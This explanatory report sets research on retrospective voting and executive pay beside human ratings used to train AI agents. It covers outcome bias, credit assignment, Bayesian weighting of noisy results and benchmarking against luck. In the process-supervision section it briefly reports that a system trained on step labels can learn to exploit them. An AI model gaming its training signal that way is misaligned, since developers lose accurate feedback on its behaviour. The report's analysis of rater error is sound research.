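# What retrospective voting research implies for training AI on human judgements of outcomes

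## Judging an agent by its results: the terms and the problem

Retrospective voting means voting for or against incumbents according to how things went during their time in office. Political scientists have gathered statistics on it since the 1930s, and much of their debate is about whether voters reward and punish governments for things no government caused, such as harvests or world prices. AI developers have a similar worry, because they often train systems on scores that people give, and a person who scores a system by how its task turned out can make the same mistake. The research on voters therefore suggests what errors to expect in such scores, but applying it to people who rate AI is an inference that only experiments on those people can confirm.

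Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, to ship a consignment. The agent finds the usual port congested and reroutes the goods through another. A storm then closes the second port. A rater, a person whose scores the developer uses in training, sees only that the goods did not arrive on time and gives the agent a low score.

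To say whether the agent deserved that score, one has to split the result in two:

result = agent's contribution + luck

The result is 1 if the goods arrive on time and 0 if they don't. Suppose that, given everything the agent could have known when it chose, the goods had a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time through the usual port and a 90 per cent chance through the other. Rerouting was worth 0.9 and staying put 0.7. The storm made the result 0, so luck was −0.9. Had the goods arrived on time, luck would have been +0.1. Luck averages out to zero over many such shipments, but in any single shipment it can be much larger than the 0.2 difference made by the agent's decision.

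How much of a result counts as the agent's contribution, and how much as luck, depends on what the agent could have known. If the forecast already showed the storm, the chance of success at the second port was never 90 per cent, and the agent is responsible for most of the failure.

Misattribution means crediting or blaming an agent for luck, as the rater in the example does when they blame the agent for the storm. Outcome bias is narrower and means judging the quality of a decision by its result when the decision-maker could not have known the result. A rater shows outcome bias if they have read the agent's reasoning, agree that the second port was the better bet, and still mark the decision down because of the storm. A rater who marks it down without having heard about the storm may just lack information.

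Raters can also give recent results too much weight. Suppose an agent handles one shipment a week and a rater scores a whole year of its work. If the score mostly reflects the last two weeks, it is a bad measure of the year, even if luck played no part in any week. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list recency effects and myopia among the human biases that probably affect raters. They base this expectation on general psychology, not on measurements of raters.

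The rater may also fail to see which of the agent's steps mattered. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which *GraphHCA* (2026) defines as working out how to attribute a final outcome to the individual decisions that produced it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how passing the final score back to every step reinforces useless actions in successful runs and weakens useful ones in failed runs. In a failed shipment, a careful comparison of two ports would get the same low mark as a mistyped customs form. This error can occur even when luck played no part, because the rater may not know how the agent caused the result.

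Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in long tasks. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers have tested credit assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while agents that fix real software routinely take 50 to 100 or more. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that agents can fail through missing actions or insufficient evidence, which leave no clearly invalid step in the record. An agent that never checked the forecast would be an example.

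### Why voters judge by results

Voters tend to re-elect incumbents, the politicians or parties in office, when times are good and remove them when times are bad. Hart and Matthews, in *Quality Control*, count this among the most widespread regularities in the study of political behaviour. Retrospective voting, as this is called, is attractive because it requires very little knowledge. Voters only have to notice whether life got better, whereas to judge a government's economic policy on its merits they would have to understand the policy, the alternatives and a fair amount of economics.

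Theorists disagree about how voters use past results. A set of notes on Morris Fiorina's 1981 book *Retrospective voting in American elections* contrasts three views. V. O. Key thought citizens cared mainly about actual policy results. Anthony Downs saw the past as an easy way to estimate what a party would do next. Fiorina held that voters use past results to form expectations about their future welfare. The difference matters for what a vote is supposed to achieve. Voters may punish bad results to give politicians a reason to avoid them, or they may treat results as evidence of competence and keep the politicians who seem competent. In both cases, the result has to carry some information about the incumbent.

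The difficulty is how much information the outcome carries. Achen (2012), in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, models a voter who sees the overall change in the economy but cannot tell how much of it the incumbent produced. In his equations, the income a voter observes is the sum of a part that depends on the incumbent's competence and a term that covers all other economic forces and the voter's own misperceptions. The shipment equation has the same form but does not include misperception, because the shipping rater knew for certain whether the goods arrived. Politicians noticed the problem long before anyone modelled it formally. After his party did badly in Pennsylvania in 1858, President James Buchanan complained that his administration controlled the price of iron no more than it controlled "the motions of the Comet".

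Achen and Bartels (2004) argue in *Blind Retrospection* that voters punish incumbents for bad times without asking whether the incumbents caused them. Their evidence includes droughts, floods and, most famously, shark attacks. They add a condition that people often omit when repeating the claim, which is that voters must have some way, however strained, to hold the government responsible for the event or for the relief effort afterwards. Such cases interest researchers because a shark attack is close to a purely irrelevant event, one that affects how people feel or fare but gives no information about the incumbent. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2017), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, describes this research as key evidence for observers who conclude that voters are not competent.

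Moffett describes a scheme by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra that divides retrospection into observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation. The shipping rater makes a mistake only in attribution. The rater observes that the goods are late, evaluates lateness as bad, attributes it to the agent and manifests the judgement as a low score.

Voters also appear to weight the end of a term most heavily. In nearly all the studies Achen reviews, only the last year or two before an election seems to count. The main exception is Douglas Hibbs, who estimates that each quarter counts 0.95 times as much as the one after it, so the first quarter of a four-year term still counts about 46 per cent as much as the last. Bartels and John Zaller got factors of 0.7 or 0.8 from slightly different versions of Hibbs's model, and at 0.8 the first quarter counts less than 4 per cent as much as the last. A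 modest change in the estimate therefore determines whether voters appear to remember the whole term or to have forgotten most of it. Forgetting makes voters' judgements less accurate, and it also lets a government that expects it serve its friends for two years and behave well for the next two.

### How a score becomes training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. When the reward comes from human judgement, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give. Finally, the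 language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The human part can take several forms. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish absolute feedback, such as a mark out of five for one piece of work, from relative feedback, such as a choice between two. Choices between two answers have become the usual form for language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard way to turn them into numbers, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

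probability that a person prefers A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, so the reward model reproduces their consistent mistakes along with their good sense.

Developers use a reward model because human judgement costs money. A model trained on a few thousand human verdicts can produce far more verdicts automatically. Shah and colleagues describe the reward model as a cheap approximation of expensive human judgement, and treat the budget for supervision as fixed, whether the limit is pay for raters or the quality of the feedback available.

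RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it beside training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of a person. A program could also score the shipment by reading the arrival log. This would remove outcome bias, since nobody would be judging the decision, but the storm would still lower the score.

How luck affects a score therefore depends on which part of the work is scored. Outcome-based feedback is a training signal that depends only on the final result, while process supervision scores the steps or decisions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction for grade-school arithmetic, where outcome-based training uses only the final answer and process-based training supervises each line of reasoning, including the last. *The Critical Horizon* (2026)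 defines an intermediate form, partial supervision, in which the learner gets a verdict on every *k*th step. With *k* = 1 this is nearly full process supervision, and once *k* reaches the length of the task, only the outcome is judged.

Step labels take a lot of work to collect. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first major mistake in each solution, using problems that had a reference solution available. They still discarded about a fifth of the data because of poor agreement or ambiguous problems, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that models trained on step labels can be biased or miscalibrated and that the system being trained can learn to exploit them, whereas a trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to cheat.

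The arithmetic definition needs adjusting to fit a shipment. A correct derivation always reaches the right answer, so an annotator can judge each step without considering chance. Sending the goods to a port that later closed was a sound step with a bad result. To score it fairly, the rater has to ask whether it was a good choice given what the agent knew at the time. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes this distinction using the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor judges good in foresight. Process supervision protects against luck only if the rater judges in foresight. A rater who already knows about the storm may mark down the choice of port even when scoring each step separately.

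### How rating differs from voting

Some earlier comparisons of RLHF with elections had a different purpose. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses voting theory to ask whether any rule can combine many people's conflicting preferences into one set of values for an AI system. This report is about how well each person judges performance, which would be a problem even if everyone wanted the same thing. For this purpose, elections and rating differ in at least three ways.

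- **The weight of one judgement.** A voter is one among millions and almost never decides an election, so careful study of the incumbent's record brings the voter little. A developer pays a rater to look, uses each judgement directly, and can check raters against one another.
- **The number and kind of decisions.** A voter makes one keep-or-replace choice after years of mixed results. Raters score thousands of separate episodes, and each score adjusts the agent without dismissing it.
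- **Repetition.** Nobody can rerun a presidential term with the same recession and a different president. A developer can often run the same task many times under the same conditions.

The first difference suggests that raters should take more care than voters, though pay doesn't guarantee that they will. Shah and colleagues warn that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on rules of thumb such as "longer is better". The rule "it arrived, so it was good" is at least as easy to apply.

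Frequent scoring should reduce the recency problem, because a rater who marks each shipment as it finishes doesn't have to remember a whole year. Laboratory work on voters usually imitates an election instead. In Hart and Matthews's experiments, participants play factory managers who watch a worker's output for sixteen weeks and then decide once whether to keep or replace the worker. Those results apply better to a rater who gives one verdict on a long run of work than to one who scores short tasks.

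Repetition is potentially the largest advantage. If one shipment goes through each port, with independent luck, the worse choice comes out ahead in 7 pairs out of 100 (0.1 × 0.7), the better choice in 27 (0.9 × 0.3), and the other 66 pairs tie. The worse choice therefore comes out ahead in about one in five of the pairs that don't tie. After a hundred shipments through each port, arrival rates near 90 and 70 per cent would leave little doubt about which is better. This kind of repetition is routine in arithmetic, where Uesato and colleagues drew 96 attempted solutions for each problem. For real freight it is slow and costly, so a developer would need a simulator with realistic storms.

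Averaging also fails when the same chance event affects every episode. If one disruption makes a hundred consignments bound for the same port miss their deadline in the same week, the hundred low scores are no more informative about the agent than one. The remedy is benchmarking, which means comparing a result with the results others reached under the same conditions, in this case other carriers with goods bound for that port that week. Voters can do something similar when they compare their own country's growth with a neighbour's.

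## Models of how a judge should treat luck

A judge is anyone who evaluates an agent, such as a voter or a rater. How hard a judge should try to separate luck from the agent's contribution depends on the judge's purpose, which may be selection or sanctioning. Selection means keeping the agents that seem able, and sanctioning means using rewards and punishments to give agents a reason to try. A freight company that tries two AI agents for a month and buys the better one is selecting. A manager who pays a human dispatcher a bonus for every on-time delivery is sanctioning, and the bonus could work even if all dispatchers were equally able.

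Scores for AI agents can be used to select or to sanction. Developers select when they compare finished versions of an AI model and release one. A reward during training is more like a sanction, because its purpose is to change behaviour. But in models of sanctioning, the agent looks ahead and weighs effort against the chance of reward, whereas reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more common whether or not the agent expected the reward. The models' predictions about effort therefore apply less directly to AI training than their predictions about selection.

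### How much one result reveals

Suppose the freight company measures an agent's skill by how many hours it saves or loses on a typical shipment, compared with the average agent. Skill has a variance of 1 across agents, so a typical agent is about an hour better or worse than average. Luck is independent of skill and has a variance of 4, so it typically moves an arrival by about two hours. If one agent's shipment arrives five hours later than average, how much worse than average should the company think that agent is?

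Let the company's estimate be some fraction *w* of the five hours. A small *w* understates real differences in skill, and a large *w* lets in too much luck. The expected squared error is

error = (1 − *w*)² × skill variance + *w*² × luck variance

Setting the derivative to zero gives the fraction with the smallest error:

*w* = skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)

If skill and luck are both normally distributed, *w* is exactly the weight that Bayes' rule gives the result. With a variance of 1 for skill and 4 for luck, *w* is 0.2, so when the result is five hours worse than average, the company should conclude that the agent is probably one hour worse than average.

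A judge who takes the result at face value (*w* = 1) has an expected squared error of 4, compared with 1 for a judge who ignores results and treats every agent as average, and 0.8 for the Bayesian judge. With this much luck, a single result helps slightly if the judge discounts it properly, but taking it at face value is worse than ignoring it.

Suppose the company also sees the weather and the port records, which account for three quarters of the luck variance. It can subtract the part of the delay that they explain, which leaves a luck variance of 1 and raises the weight on the remaining delay to 0.5. Averaging four shipments with independent luck would have the same effect, since it also divides the luck variance by four.

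Knowing the conditions makes the judge more lenient in a storm and harsher in ordinary weather. If the storm explains four of the five hours of delay, one hour remains unexplained and the company marks the agent down by half an hour. If the weather was ordinary, all five hours remain unexplained and the company marks the agent down by two and a half. Without the weather records, it would have marked the agent down by one hour in both cases.

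### When voters can see the shock

Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, applied this kind of reasoning to elections for US state governors. In the version of Wolfers's model that later critics took up, voters care about an outcome such as the level of public services:

outcome = incumbent's quality − severity of the disaster + unseen luck

An incumbent is either good or bad. Voters see the outcome and the severity of the disaster, but not the incumbent's quality or the other luck that affected the outcome. They re-elect the incumbent if they then think the incumbent is more likely to be good than the challenger.

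Rational voters adjust for the severity of a disaster before they judge the outcome. If a disaster makes the outcome one unit worse for everyone, they lower the standard for re-election by one unit. The incumbent's chance of re-election is then the same in a disaster as in ordinary times, so any link between a visible disaster and the vote reflects a mistake by the voters. Wolfers concluded from movements in oil prices that voters do make such mistakes.

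The model doesn't require voters to discount luck they cannot see. The oil price is public, but voters may not know how much of their state's growth it explains. If they don't, even rational voters will give the governor some of the credit. So the conclusion that voters err depends both on whether they knew the shock had happened and on how much they could reasonably know about its size.

### What a storm can reveal

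Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg dispute the claim that rational voters who understood a disaster perfectly would ignore it. Their AJPS summary gives the example of a city whose mayor is in charge of preparing for hurricanes. Able mayors prepare well and the others prepare badly, but nobody can tell them apart until a hurricane comes.

Suppose 70 per cent of mayors are able and only 50 per cent of challengers are. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every mayor. After a hurricane, they can see how well their city was prepared, so they re-elect the able 70 per cent, who prepared well, and replace the rest. The re-election rate falls from 100 to 70 per cent, although no voter blames any mayor for the storm. Voters also benefit from what they learned, because half of the replacements are able, which leaves 85 per cent of cities with an able mayor in the next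 term instead of 70 per cent.

The result depends on mayors starting out as the favourites. If only 30 per cent of mayors were able, voters would replace every mayor in calm years but keep the 30 per cent who had prepared well after a hurricane. An analyst would then find that hurricanes help incumbents.

To connect this with Wolfers's model, Ashworth and colleagues change one term in the equation:

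outcome = (incumbent's quality − severity of the disaster)^*k* + unseen luck

When *k* is 1, this is Wolfers's equation, and a disaster does the same damage whoever is in office. For any other *k*, the disaster changes the gap between what a good incumbent and a bad one would achieve. The table shows the results for a good incumbent of quality 1.5 and a bad one of quality 1, with unseen luck of variance 1. Voters initially think the incumbent has a two-thirds chance of being good and the challenger has a one-half chance.

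| *k* | Gap between good and bad, no disaster | Gap, disaster of severity 1 | Re-election, no disaster | Re-election, disaster of severity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 92% | 92% |
| 3/2 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 82% | 98% |

When *k* is one half, good and bad incumbents achieve almost the same results in ordinary times, so the outcome hardly ever changes voters' minds and the favourite nearly always wins. A disaster widens the gap, which makes the outcome better evidence, and some favourites lose. When *k* is three halves, a disaster narrows the gap and makes the favourite more likely to win. In Ashworth and colleagues' example of this second case, good politicians may be better at attracting investment, but a disaster can stop investment whoever is in office, so voters learn less about the incumbent than in a normal year.

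After a disaster, a rational voter should therefore lower the standard for re-election, because outcomes are worse whoever is in office. But if the disaster also makes outcomes reveal more about the incumbent, a poor outcome that the voter might have put down to chance becomes stronger evidence against the incumbent. This raises the standard for an incumbent who looked better than the challenger beforehand. The increase can exceed the initial reduction, so that voters rationally demand a better outcome after a worse disaster. When a disaster changes how much outcomes reveal, voters lower the standard by exactly the damage done only if the incumbent and challenger looked equally good beforehand.

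The direction of the effect is often predictable. More revealing outcomes hurt an incumbent if the challenger is no more likely to be good than to be bad, and no more likely to be good than the incumbent is. They help an incumbent who faces a challenger with at least an even chance of being good and at least as good a chance as the incumbent. (If both have exactly even chances, re-election doesn't change.)

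This reply shows that rational voters could produce the same pattern as blind ones, but not that real voters reason this way. Nobody has measured *k* for droughts or recessions, and the model leaves out disaster relief, which gives voters something else to learn from. The reply does rule out treating *k* = 1 as the natural default. Ashworth and colleagues point out that this choice made the equations easy to solve, and that nobody had defended it as a description of government.

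Weather could expose differences between shipping agents in the same way. In a calm week, an agent that checks the forecast and one that never does may book the same port and arrive on the same day. When a storm is forecast, their results differ. Lower average scores in stormy weeks could then be sensible, as long as the judge doesn't also mark down the agents that checked the forecast.

### Which facts belong in a score

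The economist Bengt Holmström studied the related problem of what an employer should take into account when setting pay. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a basic model in which an employee chooses how much effort to make, the employer cannot see the effort, and the result is effort plus luck. The employer announces in advance how pay will depend on the result. Linking pay to results gives the employee a reason to work, but it exposes the employee to luck, and a cautious employee has to be paid extra to accept that risk.

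The best pay scheme depends on the likelihood ratio, which is a result's probability under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The employee should get a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and lose pay when it is below 1. This scheme looks as if the employer were using the result as evidence about effort, even though the employer in this model can already predict from the scheme how hard the employee will work.

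A better result therefore need not earn the employee more pay. Suppose times are either good or bad, and results cluster around a higher level in good times than in bad. A result a little below the good-times cluster is strong evidence that times were good and the employee slacked. A lower result near the top of the bad-times cluster is evidence of hard work in difficult conditions, so the employee earns more for it under the model.

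Under Holmström's informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also published in 1979, the employer should use an additional fact if, and only if, it provides information about what the agent did that the result does not already provide. Holmström's lecture slides add that the pay scheme should leave out information that fails this test. In insurance, for example, if precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed amount towards any loss, because the burglary is evidence of carelessness but the size of the loss is not.

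Other agents' results can pass the test even though the agent doesn't control them, because they are evidence about the conditions everyone faced. This is why benchmarking is useful. In the shipment example, luck has a variance of 4. If 3 of this comes from weather that delays every carrier and 1 from accidents specific to each shipment, the average delay of many other carriers measures the shared part almost exactly. Subtracting it leaves a luck variance of 1 and raises the Bayesian weight from 0.2 to 0.5.

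A comparison with only one other carrier is weaker, because that carrier's delay also reflects its own skill and accidents. The best correction then subtracts three fifths of the other carrier's delay, because shared weather causes three fifths of the variation in that delay. If only 1 of the 4 units of luck variance were shared, the right fraction would be one fifth. Subtracting the whole delay would then be worse than making no comparison, because it would add more noise than it removed.

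Benchmarking can also remove the effects of an agent's own choices along with the effects of luck. Holmström advises against taking the oil price fully out of oil executives' pay, because executives should respond to the price when they decide what to invest in. Similarly, comparing the shipping agent only with carriers that used the same port cancels out the effect of the storm but also hides whether the agent chose the port wisely. It would be better to compare the agent with carriers that faced the same choice of ports. Holmström also warns that comparing people who work together gives them less reason to cooperate, which could matter for agents that work in teams.

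How strongly to reward the corrected result is a separate matter. When pay rises in a straight line with the result, Holmström's formula for the employee's share is

share = 1 / (1 + dislike of risk × luck variance × rate at which extra effort gets harder)

If the dislike of risk and the rate are both 1, luck variances of 4 and 1 give shares of 0.2 and 0.5. These equal the Bayesian weights in the shipping example, but for a different reason. The Bayesian judge discounts a noisy result because it is poor evidence of skill, while the employer weakens the reward because the employee dislikes risk. If the employee didn't mind risk, the best share would be 1 however noisy the result. The Bayesian reason applies to any agent whose skill is uncertain, but the employer's reason doesn't obviously apply to an AI agent in training, which has no income to protect.

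### What unseen luck costs

Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, model voters who cannot remove luck at all. In both their selection model and their sanctioning model, the voter experiences only the sum of luck and the incumbent's contribution.

In the selection model, incumbents differ in competence. The voter averages the outcomes of each term and keeps the incumbent if that average is better than what the voter expects from the alternative. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of terms, so four terms halve it compared with one. Party systems last 30 or 40 years before a major realignment, so a typical voter has only a handful of relevant terms to average. A rater who scores a hundred independent shipments, by contrast, cuts the effect of luck to a tenth.

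A judge should weight every term in office equally only if the incumbent's competence stays constant. If competence changes over time, recent performance is a better guide to the future, so giving it more weight can be rational. If developers retrained an AI agent last month, its earlier results may be of little use for predicting how it will perform.

In the sanctioning model, all politicians are equally competent, and the only question is how hard the incumbent works for the voter. Effort makes the incumbent worse off, perhaps because it means giving up graft or a favourite cause. Achen and Bartels set this loss at half the square of effort and the value of re-election at 1. The voter announces a standard and re-elects the incumbent if the outcome meets it.

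A higher standard doesn't always produce more effort. If luck has a standard deviation of 1, the best standard is about 0.4, and it draws an effort of 0.4. Raising the standard to 2 would cut effort to about 0.06, because the incumbent would probably lose anyway and has little reason to try. With the standard at its best level, a small increase in effort raises the chance of re-election by 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of luck, where 0.4 is the height of the normal curve at its peak. The incumbent works up to the point where this gain equals the cost of trying a little harder, which gives

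effort = 0.4 / standard deviation of luck

up to a maximum of 1, above which the job would not be worth the work. The table applies both models to a voter with one term of experience. The competence advantage in the second and third columns is the incumbent's lead over the alternative, and the units of effort in the last column are not comparable with it.

| Standard deviation of luck | Chance of keeping an incumbent with an advantage of 1 | Chance of keeping an incumbent with an advantage of 0.2 | Incumbent's effort |
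| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98% | 66% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 69% | 54% | 0.20 |

As luck increases, selection deteriorates fastest when the candidates are close in quality. When luck has a standard deviation of 2, the voter's choice between two slightly different candidates is not much better than a coin toss, although a clearly superior incumbent still wins re-election more than two-thirds of the time. Effort is inversely proportional to luck, so doubling luck halves effort. Long experience doesn't restore that effort, because the voter in the sanctioning model judges each term separately.

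The sanctioning model also predicts that incumbents win exactly half the time, but US presidents who run again have won about two thirds of the time. Achen and Bartels say a model can produce that rate if it lets incumbents and challengers differ in perceived competence. Real elections evidently involve some selection as well as sanctioning.

The voters in both models make the best possible use of what they can see. They average correctly and set the ideal standard, so these losses come entirely from luck they cannot observe. Although Achen and Bartels present the losses as a result of blind retrospection, the models therefore measure the value of information about luck. Voters who had that information and ignored it would do just as badly, so poor results alone cannot show whether a judge was careless or uninformed. The difference matters to developers because giving raters that information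 helps only the uninformed ones.

### Why a more competent judge can get worse results

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) argue in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that better judges do not always get better agents, because politicians respond to the kind of voters they face. When voters become better informed or more rational, politicians change their behaviour, which can help or harm voters. Studying voters' competence alone is therefore not enough to determine how well a democracy will perform.

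The Bayesian weight shows one way this could happen. Suppose skill and luck both have a variance of 1, so the judge puts a weight of 0.5 on the result. An agent that saves an extra hour through hard work raises the judge's opinion of it by half an hour. The judge then reads a thorough audit of the agent's past work, which cuts the variance in the judge's estimate of its skill from 1 to 0.25. The weight on the next result drops to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. The judge is now better at choosing between agents, but the same extra hour raises its opinion of the agent by only a fifth of an hour, so the agent has less reason to make the effort.

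Information about luck has the opposite effect. When the weather records reduced the luck variance in the shipping example, the weight on the corrected result rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and the reward for effort rose with it. A developer who wants to improve both selection and incentives should therefore tell raters about the conditions before telling them about the agent's reputation.

Voters' rationality can weaken incentives too. Achen and Bartels cite James Fearon's observation that once politicians differ in quality, a voter on election day has reason to think only about which candidate will be better from now on. A perfectly rational voter therefore cannot credibly threaten to remove an able incumbent for a bad term, and an incumbent whom everyone knows to be abler than the challenger can neglect the job for a term and still expect to win. Voters who angrily threw out anyone after a bad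 term would lose some able politicians, but their threat would be believable, so the able ones would have to work.

All of this requires an agent that anticipates how its judge will react, as politicians clearly do. An AI agent in training responds to the scores it has already received, so a rater's reasoning affects it only through those scores, unless it has also learned to predict what raters will think.

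### Telling information from misattribution

Suppose an analyst finds that scores fall whenever the weather is bad. The models allow several explanations. Raters may not have known about the weather, in which case even a perfect Bayesian would have blamed the agent for part of the delay, and nobody with the same information could have avoided this misattribution. Or the weather may have revealed which agents had planned for it, in which case the lower scores involve no misattribution. The pattern shows that raters reasoned badly only if they knew what the weather had done, learned nothing about the agent from it and still lowered their scores.

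A score that changes with luck is therefore not enough to prove misattribution. The analyst also needs to know what the judge could see, what the judge already believed, and whether the event changed how informative a result is. It helps to look separately at well-prepared and badly prepared agents, because judges who are learning from the storm should mark down only the badly prepared ones, while judges who simply punish bad times will mark down both.

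An experimenter can go further by making the outcome uninformative. The experimenter gives two groups of raters the same complete record of an agent's choice, including everything the agent knew and the true odds at each port. One group then learns that the goods arrived, and the other that a storm, which no forecast had shown, delayed them. By the informativeness principle, the result adds no information about the agent's choice, so the two groups should give the choice the same score, and any average difference between them is outcome bias. If the record leaves out the forecast, the test fails, because raters could reasonably treat the delay as a sign that the agent had missed a warning.

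Election researchers cannot give voters a complete record, but they can look for events that carry no information about a politician. Ashworth and colleagues accept that if a college team's defeat affected the incumbent's vote, that would be enough to show that voters had made a mistake, because the defeat has no bearing on how well anyone governs.

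## Records of luck being rewarded: elections, executive pay and sport

To test whether voters reward luck, economists look for a part of the economy's performance that the incumbent could not have caused and check whether it changes the vote. The oil price is convenient because it affects whole regional economies and no US governor controls it. Researchers have used similar methods to study people who ought to judge better than voters, including company boards, which set executives' pay, and football managers and basketball coaches, who know the game and watch it closely.

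### Governors and the price of oil

In *Are Voters Rational?*, Wolfers found that oil-producing states tend to keep their governors when the oil price rises and remove them when it falls. In *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) looked at every governor's race since the Second World War. High oil prices push manufacturing states towards recession, and governors there tended to lose office when prices were high, while governors in mining states benefited. A general mood for or against incumbents can't explain this, since it would have affected both groups of states in the same way.

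Leigh and Wolfers found no tendency for voters to punish governors for national recessions, which suggests that voters compared their own state's economy with the whole country's. Wolfers describes this comparison as a rule of thumb, but it fails in states whose economies swing more than the nation's. Voters in those states re-elected governors during national booms and removed them during national recessions.

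If a state's economy moves one and a half times as much as the nation's, a boom that lifts national growth 2 points above normal lifts the state's growth 3 points above normal. Voters who subtract the national figure credit the governor with 1 point of growth that the governor did nothing to produce. In a recession of the same size, they blame the governor for a 1-point shortfall the governor didn't cause. To remove the luck, they would have to subtract one and a half times the national figure, which requires knowing how strongly their state reacts to national conditions.

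A rater could make this mistake when judging an agent that ships refrigerated goods. If storms delay those goods twice as long as other cargo, a rater who subtracts the average carrier's delay from the agent's still blames the agent for half of the delay the storms caused.

Some voters do seem to allow for the role of luck in their economy. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, reasoned that if voters use the economy to judge competence, it should matter less in states where policy can do little about it. In elections for governor, they found that the economy was a poor predictor of the vote in states dominated by farming and natural resources, where weather and commodity prices drive incomes, and a better one elsewhere. The Bayesian weight on growth is also lower in a farming state, where growth depends more on luck and is weaker evidence about the governor.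 Their finding is compatible with Wolfers's result, because voters may give noisy growth less weight than usual and still give it too much.

Leigh and McLeish found that Australian voters rewarded state governments for having lower unemployment than the rest of the country, but also for low unemployment that all the states shared, according to *Attribution Error in Economic Voting* (Hayes, Imai and Shelton, 2014). The shared part is luck for a state government, and US voters apparently did not hold their governors responsible for it.

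### National leaders and the world economy

The world economy is the obvious source of luck for national leaders. Leigh (2009), in *Does the World Economy Swing National Elections?*, examined 268 democratic elections between 1978 and 1999. Leigh treated world growth as luck and a country's growth relative to the world as competence, and found that luck had the larger effect. Harford (2009), in *How can we tell incompetent from unlucky government?*, reports that incumbents typically had a 57 per cent chance of re-election. An extra percentage point of world growth raised this to 64 per cent, while an extra point of growth relative to the world raised it only to 60 per cent. In an earlier working paper, Leigh (2004) put the effect of luck at 9 per cent and that of competence at 4 per cent.

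When voters reward luck, they mainly add noise to election results, which keeps some poor leaders in office and removes some good ones. Two leaders who face the same world economy have the same luck from it, so the more competent one still has the better chance of re-election. Econlib's *Retrospective Voting*, a blog post about these figures, therefore goes too far in concluding that voters know "less than zero" about who caused what.

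Leigh's measures of luck and competence are also imperfect. A country's growth relative to the world includes national luck, such as a good harvest or a gas discovery, so part of the reward for "competence" is a reward for luck. National growth figures also contain errors, which largely cancel out in a world average. These errors make the link between relative growth and votes look weaker than it is, and may explain part of the difference between 64 and 60 per cent.

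Hayes and colleagues used trade to isolate luck more precisely. For each country, they added up the growth of its trading partners, weighting each partner by the country's exports to it as a share of the country's GDP. A country that sends exports worth 10 per cent of its GDP to the United States and 5 per cent to Germany would score 0.4 in a year when the United States grew by 2 per cent and Germany by 4. They then estimated how closely a country's growth followed this index, and used the growth it predicted, which they call imported growth, to explain changes of government. Their data cover 306 elections in 72 democracies between 1990 and 2009.

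A one-point fall in imported growth raised the chance of a change of government by between 4.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on which elections were included and how growth and changes of government were measured. Controlling for inflation and the ruling party's time in office, the chance of a change in the cabinet's ideology rose by 8.2 percentage points. This effect is large, since such a change followed 36 per cent of the elections.

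Growth in general had a smaller effect, between 2.2 and 3.8 points. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in national growth figures. These errors weaken the estimate for growth in general but mostly drop out when the researchers predict growth from the figures of many trading partners. The difference therefore doesn't mean that voters cared more about imported growth than about growth their own government produced.

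Their method also removes any boom or slump that affected every country equally in a given year. A simple comparison with the world average would miss the luck that remains. They illustrate this with a US slowdown that reduces growth in Brazil but barely affects Uruguay, because Uruguay depends less on US trade. Uruguayans who compare the two countries will credit their own government with avoiding the slowdown, even though neither government's policies caused the difference.

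The result holds up in several checks. A boom in a large country might lift its trading partners' economies and then return to it as extra demand, which would not be luck. But the effect grew slightly when Hayes and colleagues dropped the G7 countries, Brazil and India, and shrank by only around a tenth when they dropped the nine countries where they estimated this feedback to be strongest. The result is less secure in a smaller sample. In the 229 elections with data on government budgets, the effect fell to about 5 or 6 points, which could easily have arisen by chance. They attribute the change to the loss of countries from the sample, not to the budget data.

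The size of the error also depends on the country. Hayes and colleagues found that a free press, long experience of democracy and an educated population each reduced voters' response to imported growth, and that the error largely disappears in countries where these conditions are strongest. Leigh found that voters in richer and better-educated countries were more likely to reward competence. In the 2004 version of that study, higher newspaper readership was associated with smaller rewards for luck, and more television viewing with smaller rewards for competence. In the published version, Leigh calls the evidence on the media only suggestive.

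### Presidents and commodity prices in Latin America

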